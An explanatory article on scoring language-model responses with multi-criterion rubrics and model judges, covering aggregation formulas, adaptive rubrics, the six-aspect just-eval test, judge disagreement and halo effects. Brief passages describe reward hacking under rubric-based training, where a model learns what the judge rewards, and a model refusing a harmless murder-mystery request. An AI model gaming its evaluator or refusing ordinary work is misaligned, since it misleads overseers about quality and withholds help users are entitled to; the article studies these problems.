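# Rubrics with several criteria for judging language-model responses: fixed and adaptive standards

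## What is a rubric with several criteria, and how does a model judge apply it?

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with weights, for scoring a piece of work. Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics, and researchers now use them to score the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A second language model, called the judge, usually does the scoring. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the use of rubrics to educational measurement. They want the criteria to be explicit, organised, independent of one another, and worded so that different evaluators can check each one and get the same result. The last condition is hard to meet because two careful readers can disagree about whether an answer is "clear".

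Rubrics were first used to measure the quality of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) recounts how developers began using them for training as well in late 2024 and 2025. Training by trial and error had worked well where a program could check the answer, and developers wanted a way to check responses to other prompts nearly as well.

### Why open-ended answers need a written standard

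Some answers need no rubric. A computer can compare the answer to an arithmetic problem with the known result, or run code against its tests. A request for travel advice has many acceptable answers and no answer key, so someone has to judge the quality of a response, and another person may judge it differently.

One overall mark is quick to give, but it hides a response's particular strengths and weaknesses. Suppose two explanations of a prescription both get 6 out of 10. One has every fact right but is full of jargon, while the other is well written but states the wrong dose. Anyone who sees only the marks will treat the two as equally good, and a developer won't know what to fix. The mark also doesn't show what the judge took "good" to mean. When a judge weighs several qualities at once, its impression of one can affect its view of the others, which psychologists call a halo effect. Rao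 and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, give this as a reason to score criteria separately, and add that separate scores let researchers find which criteria a judge handles unreliably.

Whoever writes a rubric still has to judge which criteria to include and how much each one counts, but they do so in advance and in writing, so other people can object.

### One evaluation from start to finish

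In an invented example, a user asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer and how to reheat it. The response advises the user to cool the rice quickly, freeze it within the hour, and reheat it until it steams all the way through. The rubric has three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. For each criterion, the judge reads the prompt, the response and that one criterion, then returns a verdict and a short reason.

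| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Judge's reason | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the rice quickly and freeze it within about an hour | 5 | met | Gives both instructions | 5 |
| Says to reheat the rice until steaming hot throughout | 3 | met | Says so in the last sentence | 3 |
| Says how long the rice keeps in the freezer | 2 | missed | Mentions no storage time | 0 |

What remains is to turn three verdicts into one number. The rule for doing so is the aggregation, and the usual one is a normalised weighted sum:

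$$\text{score} = \frac{w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_m s_m}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_m}$$

Here *m* is the number of criteria, each *w* is a weight, and each *s* is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The rice answer gets (5 + 3 + 0) / 10 = 0.8. Rubrics differ in length, and dividing by the total weight keeps a long rubric from producing higher scores than a short one for equally good answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, for example, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt. Adding or averaging in this way is still the default, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), but some other rules don't let minor points make up for a major omission.

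Real systems follow much the same steps. Autorubric, open-source software by Rao and Callison-Burch, sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call and requires a reason with every verdict. The judge can also mark a criterion as one it cannot assess, so it does not have to guess when a response contains too little information. The reasons help people audit the scores, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that the reasons are after-the-fact rationalisations and do not replace human review.

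### Scales, comparisons and penalties

The rice example embodies several choices that could have gone the other way.

A model judge can score a response on each criterion separately or use the rubric to give one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues also tried the overall method, in which the judge received the whole list, with each item labelled by importance, and returned a single rating from 1 to 10. With this method the designer doesn't have to choose numerical weights, but nobody can see how the judge traded one item against another.

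It also uses yes/no verdicts. Chen and colleagues distinguish these verdicts, which settle "whether", from scales, which settle "how much". A yes/no verdict suits a requirement like "states a storage time" but is a poor fit for depth or clarity, which come in degrees. A judge can record those degrees on a scale from 1 to 5 if the designer describes each level. Without those descriptions, Rao and Callison-Burch note, the ratings may bunch on a single value such as 3. A rating must be converted to a number between 0 and 1 before it enters the formula. If the third rice criterion used a five-point scale with 1 worth nothing and 5 worth full marks, a 3 would count as 0.5, and the total would rise to (5 + 3 + 1) / 10 = 0.9. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, similarly describe checklists as easy to add up but coarse, and scales with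 described levels as better at distinguishing responses. Free-text criticism is the most expressive format and the hardest to turn into a number.

The judge in the example sees one response at a time. It could instead see two and pick the better one. Lambert explains that Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early method of training on a model's own feedback, used comparisons for part of its data. A model received a prompt, some written principles and two responses labelled A and B, and chose between them. A comparison shows which response is better but not how good either one is. If both are poor, the judge still picks a winner, whereas a score of 0.2 for each would show that both are poor.

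Every criterion in the example so far describes something good. A penalty criterion describes a fault and has a negative weight. The rice rubric could have a fourth criterion, "recommends leaving the rice out overnight to cool", with weight −4. The standard formula, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets out, subtracts the penalty from the points earned, divides by the sum of the positive weights, and sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. The answer keeps its score of 0.8 if it avoids the fault and drops to (8 − 4) / 10 = 0.4 if it doesn't. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant that adds points for avoiding the fault instead of subtracting a penalty, and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, here 14. The answer then scores 12/14, or 0.86, without the fault and 8/14, or 0.57, with it. Both formulas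 can give odd scores. Under the variant, a blank reply earns 4/14 because it avoids the fault. Under the standard formula, a blank reply and a reply consisting only of the dangerous advice both score 0.

The wording of a penalty item also has to match the sign of its weight. Two sample rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues show how easily a mismatch can occur. In a rubric for a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic, the penalty item has weight −1 and describes a fault: the response does not mention the risk of correcting the acidity too fast. In a rubric for a chemistry question about boric acid, the penalty item also has weight −1 but describes correct behaviour: the answer must not make a certain mistaken assumption. A judge that read the chemistry item literally and marked it "met" would take a point from a correct answer. In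 their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues gave penalty items a positive weight of 0.9 and relied on positive phrasing, such as "avoids misinformation". That fixes the chemistry item, but the medical item, taken literally, would then reward the omission.

### From one fixed list to a list that changes

The same formula applies whatever the source of the criteria. It helps to order these sources by how much their criteria adapt to each case, much as Shan and Shao do in their survey.

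A fixed rubric applies the same criteria to every prompt and every model. Gunjal and colleagues used one for comparison, with equally weighted generic items such as "response is concise" and "response contains correct information". Items this broad amount to aspects, which are general qualities desirable in almost any response. A well-known set of aspects is helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety.

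Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a more adaptive rubric in *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*. They wrote a set of criteria beforehand, then had a model choose the relevant ones for each question and let it propose new ones. For example, a criterion about admitting the limits of one's knowledge is relevant to a request for the latest news but not to a request for a limerick. A response to the news request that falsely presents its information as current would score badly on that criterion.

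A rubric can also be written from scratch for one prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. One criterion is that the response names exactly five artifacts, and another is that each comes from a different culture and period. These criteria would make little sense for most other prompts. A rubric is task-specific whether its criteria are chosen from a menu or written for one prompt, because in both cases the prompt determines what the judge looks for.

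In the most flexible case, the list of criteria changes while a model is in training. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, show why this is needed with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The original rubric rewards any response that mentions limewater turning milky. Two responses therefore get full marks, although one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds a true but irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. In their proposed method, a language model compares responses from the model in training with responses from an earlier version of it or from the version before training began. It looks for differences that the rubric misses and writes new criteria with their own weights, which are added to the old ones before the next update. Such a list is an evolving rubric,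 and "adaptive criteria" refers to both task-specific and evolving rubrics.

### Three uses, and the pressure each puts on the score

The simplest use of a rubric is to test a finished model without changing it. Evaluators collect the model's responses to a set of prompts, have the judge score them, and average the scores. ResearcherBench, which Rao and Callison-Burch used to try out their software, tests AI research assistants this way, with 65 expert questions and 931 criteria.

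A rubric can also help tune a prompt, which here means the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. Singla and colleagues start with a line like "You are a helpful assistant" and have the model answer sample questions. A judge scores and comments on the answers, and another model uses this feedback to rewrite the instructions. They keep the most promising versions and repeat the process, changing only the text of the instructions.

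The third use is as the reward in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. At each moment it switches the heater on or off and earns a reward of 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target. It switches at random at first, but over many rounds it settles on behaviour that brings more reward, such as turning the heater on when the room is cold. The rule that links each situation to an action is called the policy.

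With a language model, the policy is the model, the situation is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the reward is the rubric score. Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 responses to each prompt, had the judge score them all, and adjusted the model so that responses above the group's average became more likely and those below it less likely. If four responses scored 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the average would be 0.6, and the model would shift towards whatever the first two have in common. That might be better advice, but it might equally be a turn of phrase that the judge tends to score highly, because the update depends only on the scores.

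The three uses differ in how strongly they optimize the score. A plain test only measures it. Prompt tuning searches for a prompt that raises it, but tries a limited number of prompts, and each can only draw out what the model can already do. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, about seven billion of them in the model that Gunjal and colleagues trained. One pass through one of their sets of 20,000 prompts, with 16 responses to each, would produce 320,000 scored responses. Lambert calls reinforcement learning "a very strong optimizer" and notes that it moves a model further from its starting point than best-of-N sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

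Optimisation pressure matters because the score is only a proxy for quality. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the score can keep rising as optimisation gets stronger while the quality people care about levels off or falls. This is one form of reward hacking, and it can also happen in best-of-N sampling. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which covers AI agents that revise themselves using a judge's scores, says to expect trouble when the system can learn what the judge rewards and satisfying the judge is easier than doing the task well.

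This order doesn't always hold. A long search over prompts may exert more pressure than a short training run, and even a test exerts some pressure once a company uses the results to choose which model to release.

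## What do scores for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety tell us?

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, combined these six aspects to test an idea about training. A base model has only learned to continue text, and companies usually turn it into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations and human preferences. Lin and colleagues suspected that this extra training mostly teaches a style of answering, which a well-chosen prompt could supply instead. They compared answers on separate aspects because, they argued, a single verdict on which answer was better might favour long or polite answers without showing why.

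Other researchers were also splitting quality into parts. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) defined twelve skills, including logical correctness, factuality, readability and conciseness, and had a model pick the three most important for each prompt. For HelpSteer2, a dataset NVIDIA released in 2024, people rated responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Lin and colleagues applied the same five general qualities to every ordinary request, adding safety for malicious ones.

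### How the test works

The just-eval-instruct test has 1,000 prompts from five existing datasets. Of these, 800 are ordinary requests for things such as advice, explanations, code and stories. They come from AlpacaEval (420), LIMA (300) and MT-Bench (80). The other 200 try to get harmful responses from the model, with 100 taken from a collection of attacks by human testers and 100 from the MaliciousInstruct dataset. GPT-4 scored the responses to the 800 ordinary prompts on five aspects, and ChatGPT scored the responses to the other 200 on safety alone.

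| Aspect | Description of a 5 | Description of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Fully helps the user, with a relevant solution | Offers little or no help |
| Clarity | Clear and logically structured | Disjointed or confusing |
| Factuality | Entirely correct and accurate | Has significant factual errors |
| Depth | Goes deeply into the topic | Barely scratches the surface |
| Engagement | Engaging and human-like in tone | Robotic or boring |
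| Safety | Does not go along with the malicious request; redirects or holds back harmful detail | Promotes harm or gives dangerous instructions |

The scale runs from 1, "strongly disagree", through 3, "neutral", to 5, "strongly agree". For safety, the judge's instructions describe all five levels. For the other five aspects, they describe only the two ends, so the judge has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. The judge scores these five aspects in a single reply, writing a short reason before each score. Scoring them together could cause a halo effect.

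Lin and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-4, against people in two ways. Annotators approved 94.1% of a sample of its written reasons. For 100 prompts, people also compared pairs of responses and either picked the better one or called them equal. Their choices agreed with the judge's 87.8% of the time.

Both figures are encouraging, but neither shows that a 4 for depth is the right score. Someone who reads a plausible reason may approve it without working out what score they would have given. The pairs tested overall preference, not the separate aspects. People also called a tie in 71% of cases in one comparison and 75% in the other, so most pairs had no clear winner for the judge to pick.

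### What a profile shows that an average hides

Lin and colleagues tested a prompting method called URIAL, which puts a general instruction and a few fixed sample conversations before the user's question and leaves the model unchanged. The standard version has three sample conversations. A longer version has eight, with the extra five covering mathematics, coding, poetry, step-by-step procedures and safety. The table gives their scores for Llama-2-7b, a small base model from 2023, along with two assistants that other developers made from it by further training.

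| Model | Helpfulness | Clarity | Factuality | Depth | Engagement | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, plain prompt | 3.05 | 3.83 | 3.14 | 2.69 | 3.09 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7b, URIAL, 3 examples | 4.22 | 4.81 | 4.16 | 3.88 | 4.65 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7b, URIAL, 8 examples | 4.08 | 4.79 | 4.09 | 3.68 | 4.61 | 4.97 | 4.37 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 4.10 | 4.83 | 4.26 | 3.91 | 4.70 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
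| Vicuna-7b | 4.43 | 4.85 | 4.33 | 4.04 | 4.51 | 4.60 | 4.46 |

Eight examples score slightly higher than three on average, but only because safety rose from 4.29 to 4.97. Every other aspect fell, and without safety, three examples average 4.34 and eight average 4.25. The choice therefore depends on how much safety matters for the intended use. Using an equal-weight average already settles that question by giving safety one sixth of the total. Lin and colleagues recommended three examples, for balance and lower cost.

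Some of the drops are small enough to be chance. When Lin and colleagues swapped one set of three examples for another on a different model, Mistral-7b, no aspect's score changed by more than 0.03. One swap gives only a rough guide to chance variation, but it suggests that the 0.02 drop in clarity is noise, while the 0.20 drop in depth probably reflects a real change in the answers.

The last two rows are just 0.01 apart on average. Yet Vicuna-7b leads by 0.33 on helpfulness, and Llama-2-7b-chat leads by 0.40 on safety.

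### What each aspect can miss

Clarity scores differ little among competent assistants, so they add nearly the same amount to each one's average score. Lin and colleagues tested 13 set-ups that had either further training or the URIAL prompt. Their clarity scores all fell between 4.79 and 4.99, while their depth scores ranged from 3.68 to 4.57. Clarity scores did distinguish these assistants from a base model with a plain prompt, which was useful to measure in 2023.

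A high clarity score also doesn't mean that an answer is right. One sample question was whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name. Mistral-7b-Instruct, the trained version of Mistral-7b, replied that it had not. GPT-4 gave this answer 1 for helpfulness, 1 for factuality and 5 for clarity. It kept clarity separate from correctness, as intended, noting that the answer was easy to understand "despite being incorrect".

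GPT-4, the judge, was less discerning with a request for an original twist in a murder mystery. Llama-2-70b, a larger base model, produced ten ideas with the URIAL prompt, and GPT-4 gave the response 5 on all five aspects, calling the ideas unique. Yet in each of the last five, the killer turns out to be someone previously considered a victim, a witness, a suspect, a red herring or a minor character, and the version with a suspect is hardly a twist.

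Judges can be told to look for this kind of padding. The clarity prompt in *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) instructs the judge to be harsh, use the full scale and deduct marks for overlapping points, even if they are worded differently. Under those instructions, the ten twists should lose marks for clarity. But a harsher prompt can also lower every score, so lower scores alone do not show that the judge is better at telling responses apart.

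The depth aspect favours thorough answers and no aspect favours short ones, so longer answers can score higher overall even when they are less accurate. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, used the same scoring prompt, with a later version of GPT-4 as judge, on answers to 434 short questions about contested topics. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers averaged 98 words and scored 4.65 for factuality but only 3.08 for depth. Llama-2-7b-chat's averaged 412 words and scored 4.26 for factuality and 4.48 for depth. Averaged over the five aspects, Llama-2-7b-chat's answers scored 4.47 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's scored 4.03.

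Some users would prefer answers with more context, since contested questions often need it. Users who want a quick, correct answer would not, and the rubric has no score for brevity. FLASK, by contrast, scores conciseness separately.

Depth also depends on more than length. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 averaged 154 words and scored 4.33 for depth, while Llama-2-70b-chat averaged 258 words and scored 4.28. A short answer can score well for depth by fitting more into fewer words, but being short does not itself raise the score.

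The judge has no search tool or reference answer, so the factuality score measures how well a response agrees with what the judge learned in training. GPT-4's training data covered the renaming of Facebook's parent company to Meta, but a judge trained before the change could have rejected the new name as an error and accepted the outdated one.

Ye and colleagues measured how much a reference answer helps GPT-4 score responses as people do. On 200 prompts, they compared GPT-4's scores with people's, using a correlation that is 1 when the two rank responses identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.680 when GPT-4 had a reference answer and 0.516 when it didn't. These figures cover all twelve skills, so they don't isolate factuality, but a reference is an obvious help in checking facts.

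Sometimes the factuality question hardly applies. The judge gave the murder-mystery ideas a 5 for factuality, although it noted that they contained no factual information. Llama-2-70b-chat refused the same request because murder mysteries might upset people, and the judge gave its refusal a 3, commenting that it contained no factual errors. Neither score measures accuracy, yet both go into the average. Letting the judge skip aspects that don't apply would have kept them out.

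The safety score depends heavily on how researchers run the test. Singla and colleagues used the same 1,000 prompts to test their method of tuning prompts with adaptive criteria, and stopped reporting safety because every method scored consistently high. But *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) reports a safety score of 2.00 for Mistral-7b-Instruct, against 4.75 in the 2023 study. One possible cause is the judge, because the later experiments used GPT-4 and Lin and colleagues had used ChatGPT for safety. Another is the standing instructions given to the model, which can make it more cautious. Llama-2-7b-chat scored 5.00 in both studies, so the later judge did not give every model a lower score.

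The scores leave another gap because the ordinary and malicious requests are judged on different criteria. Answers to the 800 ordinary requests get no safety score, so dangerous advice about food storage or medicine would count only as a factual error or as poor help. Answers to the 200 malicious requests get no helpfulness score, so a blunt refusal can earn the same safety score of 5 as one that points the user towards a counsellor. The helpfulness scores for ordinary requests do reflect some excessive caution, as when the refusal to discuss murder mysteries scored 1.

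*DailySafe* (2026), a test of everyday conversations that include images, scores safety and helpfulness separately on the same conversation. Under its instructions, the judge should not assume that a response that does well on one also does well on the other, or treat style and length as substitutes for the criteria.

### A prompting method that resembles its test

Under URIAL's instruction, answers should be "well-structured", give "detailed information" and have an "engaging tone". The rubric defines clarity partly as good structure, depth as detail, and engagement as an engaging, human-like tone. The sample conversations show the same traits. A typical answer opens with a greeting, explains each item in a numbered list, and closes with a summary and an offer of more help. Another answer declines to help torture a friend who stole money, and suggests talking to someone trusted or going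 to the police.

This resemblance may have raised URIAL's scores. Lin and colleagues don't report this, but the pattern of gains is consistent with it. Llama-2-7b scored 3.23 for engagement and 2.67 for depth when given three plain sample answers, compared with 4.65 and 3.88 with URIAL's styled ones. Factuality rose less, from 3.56 to 4.16. Safety rose most, from 1.97 to 4.29, which is unsurprising because one of URIAL's samples demonstrates a refusal.

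The resemblance could simply reflect what people prefer. Lin and colleagues say they chose the style because people tend to prefer how ChatGPT answers, and a rubric meant to capture people's preferences would naturally include the same traits. Their human comparisons give this some support. On Mistral-7b, people preferred URIAL's answers in 20.0% of cases and the trained version's in 8.9%, a modest lead given that the remaining 71.1% were ties.

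In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested the link between style and score more directly. They had GPT-4o rewrite 20 sample answers in different styles, showed a base model one sample at a time before it answered new questions, and measured how much each aspect's score changed compared with showing no sample. Samples in their original style raised the depth score by 0.19 on average, and longer rewrites raised it by 0.42. Rewriting the samples as an introduction, steps and a summary increased the gain in clarity from 0.34 to 0.74. The original samples lowered engagement by 0.56, while versions with a more human tone raised it by 0.75.

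These results show that a developer can raise the score for a chosen aspect by changing the style of the samples, but not whether users were better served. The human-tone rewrites also increased the gain in factuality, from 0.77 to 1.25, although a friendlier sample about one topic doesn't teach the model facts about another. The model may have drawn on its knowledge better after seeing such a sample, or the judge may have mistaken a confident, friendly tone for accuracy. Distinguishing these explanations would require an independent check of the facts.

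### The same rubric under different judges

A score depends on the judge as well as the answer. Three groups applied the six-aspect rubric to Mistral-7b with URIAL's three examples, on nearly the same set of prompts. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge in 2023, Singla and colleagues used the later GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, and Hua and colleagues used GPT-4o in 2025.

| Aspect | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | GPT-4o (2025) |
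|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.57 | 3.62 | 4.41 |
| Clarity | 4.89 | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| Factuality | 4.50 | 3.75 | 4.43 |
| Depth | 4.18 | 2.70 | 3.90 |
| Engagement | 4.74 | 3.41 | 4.57 |
| Average of the five | 4.58 | 3.56 | 4.42 |

Singla and colleagues describe their newer judge as stricter and more accurate. The table shows that it is stricter, but low scores don't establish that it is more accurate. Newer judges also aren't always stricter, since GPT-4o came after GPT-4 Turbo and its scores are close to the original ones.

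Each group probably generated its own responses, so the judge may not account for the whole difference. Lin and colleagues and Singla and colleagues both tested gpt-4-0613, a fixed version of GPT-4, as one of the assistants. Its answers should have been similar in the two studies, which makes its scores easier to compare. Its average over the five aspects still fell from 4.77 to 4.24. Clarity barely changed, from 4.99 to 4.93, but depth dropped from 4.49 to 3.49 and engagement from 4.61 to 3.53. The two judges seem to apply similar standards for clarity but to differ by about a point on depth and engagement.

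Some rankings reversed under the new judge, which would not have happened if it had lowered every score by the same amount. In 2023, Mistral-7b with URIAL beat its trained version by 4.58 to 4.38 on the five aspects, one of the main results supporting the idea that a prompt can replace further training. In the 2024 scores, it lost by 3.56 to 3.66. Llama-2-70b with URIAL also went from winning by 4.69 to 4.60 to losing by 3.97 to 4.07. These margins are small, and the trained models may have had different standing instructions in the two studies, but the two sets of scores lead to opposite conclusions about whether prompting beat further training.

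Researchers still use the rubric, though Llama-2 and Mistral-7b are now old models. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to present several defensible viewpoints on a question. The training reward measured how many human viewpoints an answer covered and whether those viewpoints were distinct. To test overall quality, they gave GPT-5.4 the prompt for the five ordinary aspects, with the 2023 wording almost unchanged.

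Fu and colleagues' results are more reassuring about changing judges. Both GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4.1 scored five of the systems they compared. Each system's average differed by less than 0.1 between the two judges, and both judges ranked the five in the same order. These scores agree much more closely than the 2023 and 2024 scores for Mistral-7b, so replacing a judge doesn't always upset a comparison. But they report only averages across the aspects for these systems, so larger differences could have cancelled out if, for example, one judge was tougher on depth and the other on engagement.

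## How far can a judge's scores on separate criteria be trusted?

When a judge returns six scores, they may measure six different qualities or all reflect a single overall judgment. Changing the judge can reverse a ranking, as it did for the six aspects, but using the same judge throughout would not show whether the scores measure different things. Anyone who wants to act on a separate score for depth or factuality needs to know how much information it adds to the other scores.

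### One impression, several scores

A good impression on one criterion can raise a judge's scores on others. Psychologists already knew this halo effect from human raters, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces it to work by Edward Thorndike in 1920. Suppose a response about a tax deadline is friendly and well organised but gives the wrong date. A model judge that has just awarded 5 for clarity might then award 4 for factuality, because the high clarity score influences the next one. The wrong date barely lowers the factuality score, so a developer learns little from it beyond what the clarity score already showed.

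Even a perfect judge would give correlated scores, because people who write clearly often reason well too, so correlation alone does not prove a halo effect. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports heavy overlap among five criteria across 210 pieces of work by AI research agents, and suggests that the five scores reflect two or three underlying qualities. Each criterion still contributed to the decision to accept or reject a piece of work, three of them mainly by blocking work that fell below their threshold. Averaging such criteria counts the same quality more than once, but dropping some of them could let through work with one serious fault.

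Researchers separate a halo effect from real overlap between criteria by estimating how good each piece of writing is, then measuring the correlation that remains among a judge's scores after accounting for that quality. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applied this method to 12 model judges of essays. The remaining correlation averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, so some judges distinguished between the criteria far less than others. Four of the 12 exceeded 0.26, the figure for a human rater with a strong halo effect.

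Halo figures depend heavily on the statistical model used to calculate them. Figures for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model covered only people, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also covered language-model judges. Comparing halo figures from different studies is therefore not very informative.

### One call for each criterion

The usual remedy for the halo effect is to score each criterion in a separate call, as Autorubric by Rao and Callison-Burch does. A judge scoring factuality then can't see that it gave the response 5 for clarity, so that score can't influence the new one. But the judge still reads the whole response in every call, and a friendly tone can influence each score. The method takes one call per judge per criterion, so three judges and ten criteria require 30 calls.

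Rao and Callison-Burch built CHARM-100, a test set in which a general impression would mislead the judge. Some of the responses in its 100 chatbot conversations mix strengths and weaknesses, such as a natural style and wrong facts. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label for factual accuracy in 87% of cases. On the four criteria with graded scales (satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity), it matched the exact label in only 38% to 58% of cases, but came within one step of it in 85% to 93%.

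The same judge recognised 70% of the responses labelled too short but 14% of those labelled too long. A single overall score would not have shown this weakness. However, a language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels. A second round of annotation, covering 50 of the conversations, agreed fairly well with the labels.

Judges also make errors on precise yes/no criteria. On 27 criteria for college chemistry answers, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of verdicts. Showing it five graded examples raised this to 80.7%. A much older and smaller model that other researchers had trained on graded answers reached 86.8%.

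Separate scores also show where judges disagree. On ResearcherBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time and ranked three research assistants in the same order. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth. A developer could send the analysis criteria to a human reviewer and leave the rest to the judges.

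The choice of judge made more difference than the safeguards around it. With Autorubric's default settings, Gemini 3 Flash matched 60.4% of the CHARM-100 labels, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and the small Llama-3.1-8B 19.4%. Compared with a bare set-up, the defaults added 3.1 points for Gemini, 2.7 for GPT and 0.2 for Llama. Letting the three judges vote gave 57.1%, worse than Gemini alone. The main experiments do not compare judging each criterion in a separate call with judging them all in one call, so they do not show how much separate calls help.

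### Does splitting the rubric make the score more accurate?

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, compares five ways to grade with a rubric. It uses responses that experts had scored: 235 school essays, 596 replies to harmful requests, 48 answers to specialised biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. For each method, it measures the average distance between the judge's score and the experts', as a fraction of the scale. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 on the first three sets, where lower is better.

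| Method | How it works | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | One call with the whole rubric returns one score | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 |
| Metaprompting | A model rewrites the rubric in more detail before the judge uses it | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 |
| List of items | The judge gives a yes/no verdict on each item in its own call, and the verdicts are summed | – | – | 0.144 |
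| Criteria decomposition | A model breaks the rubric into weighted criteria and sub-criteria | 0.136 | 0.235 | – |
| DSPy | A program searches for instructions that reduce the error on practice examples | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 |

In every case, the simplest method was the best or nearly the best. Several gaps in the essay and biology columns are too small to mean much, but those for harmful requests are large. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. They suspect that the automatic search overfitted to its practice examples, which a language model had written, and that the longer rubrics from metaprompting added noise.

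The experiment changed several things at once, so its result may not be due to separate criteria alone. Criteria decomposition divided the original rubric into parts. A model, o4-mini, also wrote new criteria, and a program fitted their weights to 85 synthetic examples. Any of these steps could have added error. The essay experts had also given one overall mark from a rubric designed for that purpose, so a judge that did the same had an advantage. The result is a good reason not to break up a holistic rubric automatically, but it is weaker evidence against a rubric whose author meant the criteria to be separate.

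The biology questions allow a fairer comparison because each came with its own list of 1 to 22 items, which a judge could assess together or in separate calls without anyone rewriting them. Separate calls increased the error slightly for the two larger models, from 0.120 to 0.144 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.131 to 0.146 for GPT-4o. They reduced it for the smaller models, from 0.152 to 0.136 for GPT-4.1 mini, from 0.175 to 0.148 for GPT-4o mini, and from 0.263 to 0.155 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The comparison used just 48 answers, so only Haiku's improvement is clearly distinguishable from chance.

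Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to apply many criteria at once. If so, separate calls mainly help weak judges, and stronger ones may not need them for an accurate total. All five judges predate 2026, and they left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Their error measure also doesn't account for the detail lost in a single score, such as which requirement the response missed.

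### Do detailed criteria help at all?

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, gave judges increasingly detailed instructions and measured how well their scores matched people's. They used eight datasets with 34 criteria, from the fluency of a news summary to the logic of a mathematical solution. One prompt asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5. Another also named the criterion, such as "logicality". The fullest prompt defined the criterion and described each score. The table shows the correlation with human scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

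| Judge | General quality | Name of criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion improved GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with people, but describing it added almost nothing. Murugadoss and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned what people mean by words like "coherence". Its correlation with people's scores was the highest in the test but still moderate, at 0.47, and the full rubric did not narrow the remaining gap. The two smallest Llama and Mistral models gained more from the descriptions, while Phi-3 did worse with them.

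The averages also leave out differences between tasks. Across the judges, full descriptions raised the correlation from 0.273 to 0.340 on one set of stories and from 0.349 to 0.392 on step-by-step reasoning. On FLASK, the set of twelve skills, they made no difference.

Murugadoss and colleagues tested perplexity, which measures how improbable a piece of text is according to a model and requires no instructions. On criteria about writing quality, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with people's scores, compared with 0.44 for the prompted judge's scores. A judge's apparent skill at scoring prose may therefore come partly from favoring text that resembles its training data.

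Judges have improved since then, but the finding still seems to hold for general preferences. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.5, a much newer model, which of two responses people had preferred. It was right in 70.3% of cases with no rubric, and its accuracy with seven rubrics ranged from 67.9% to 70.5%.

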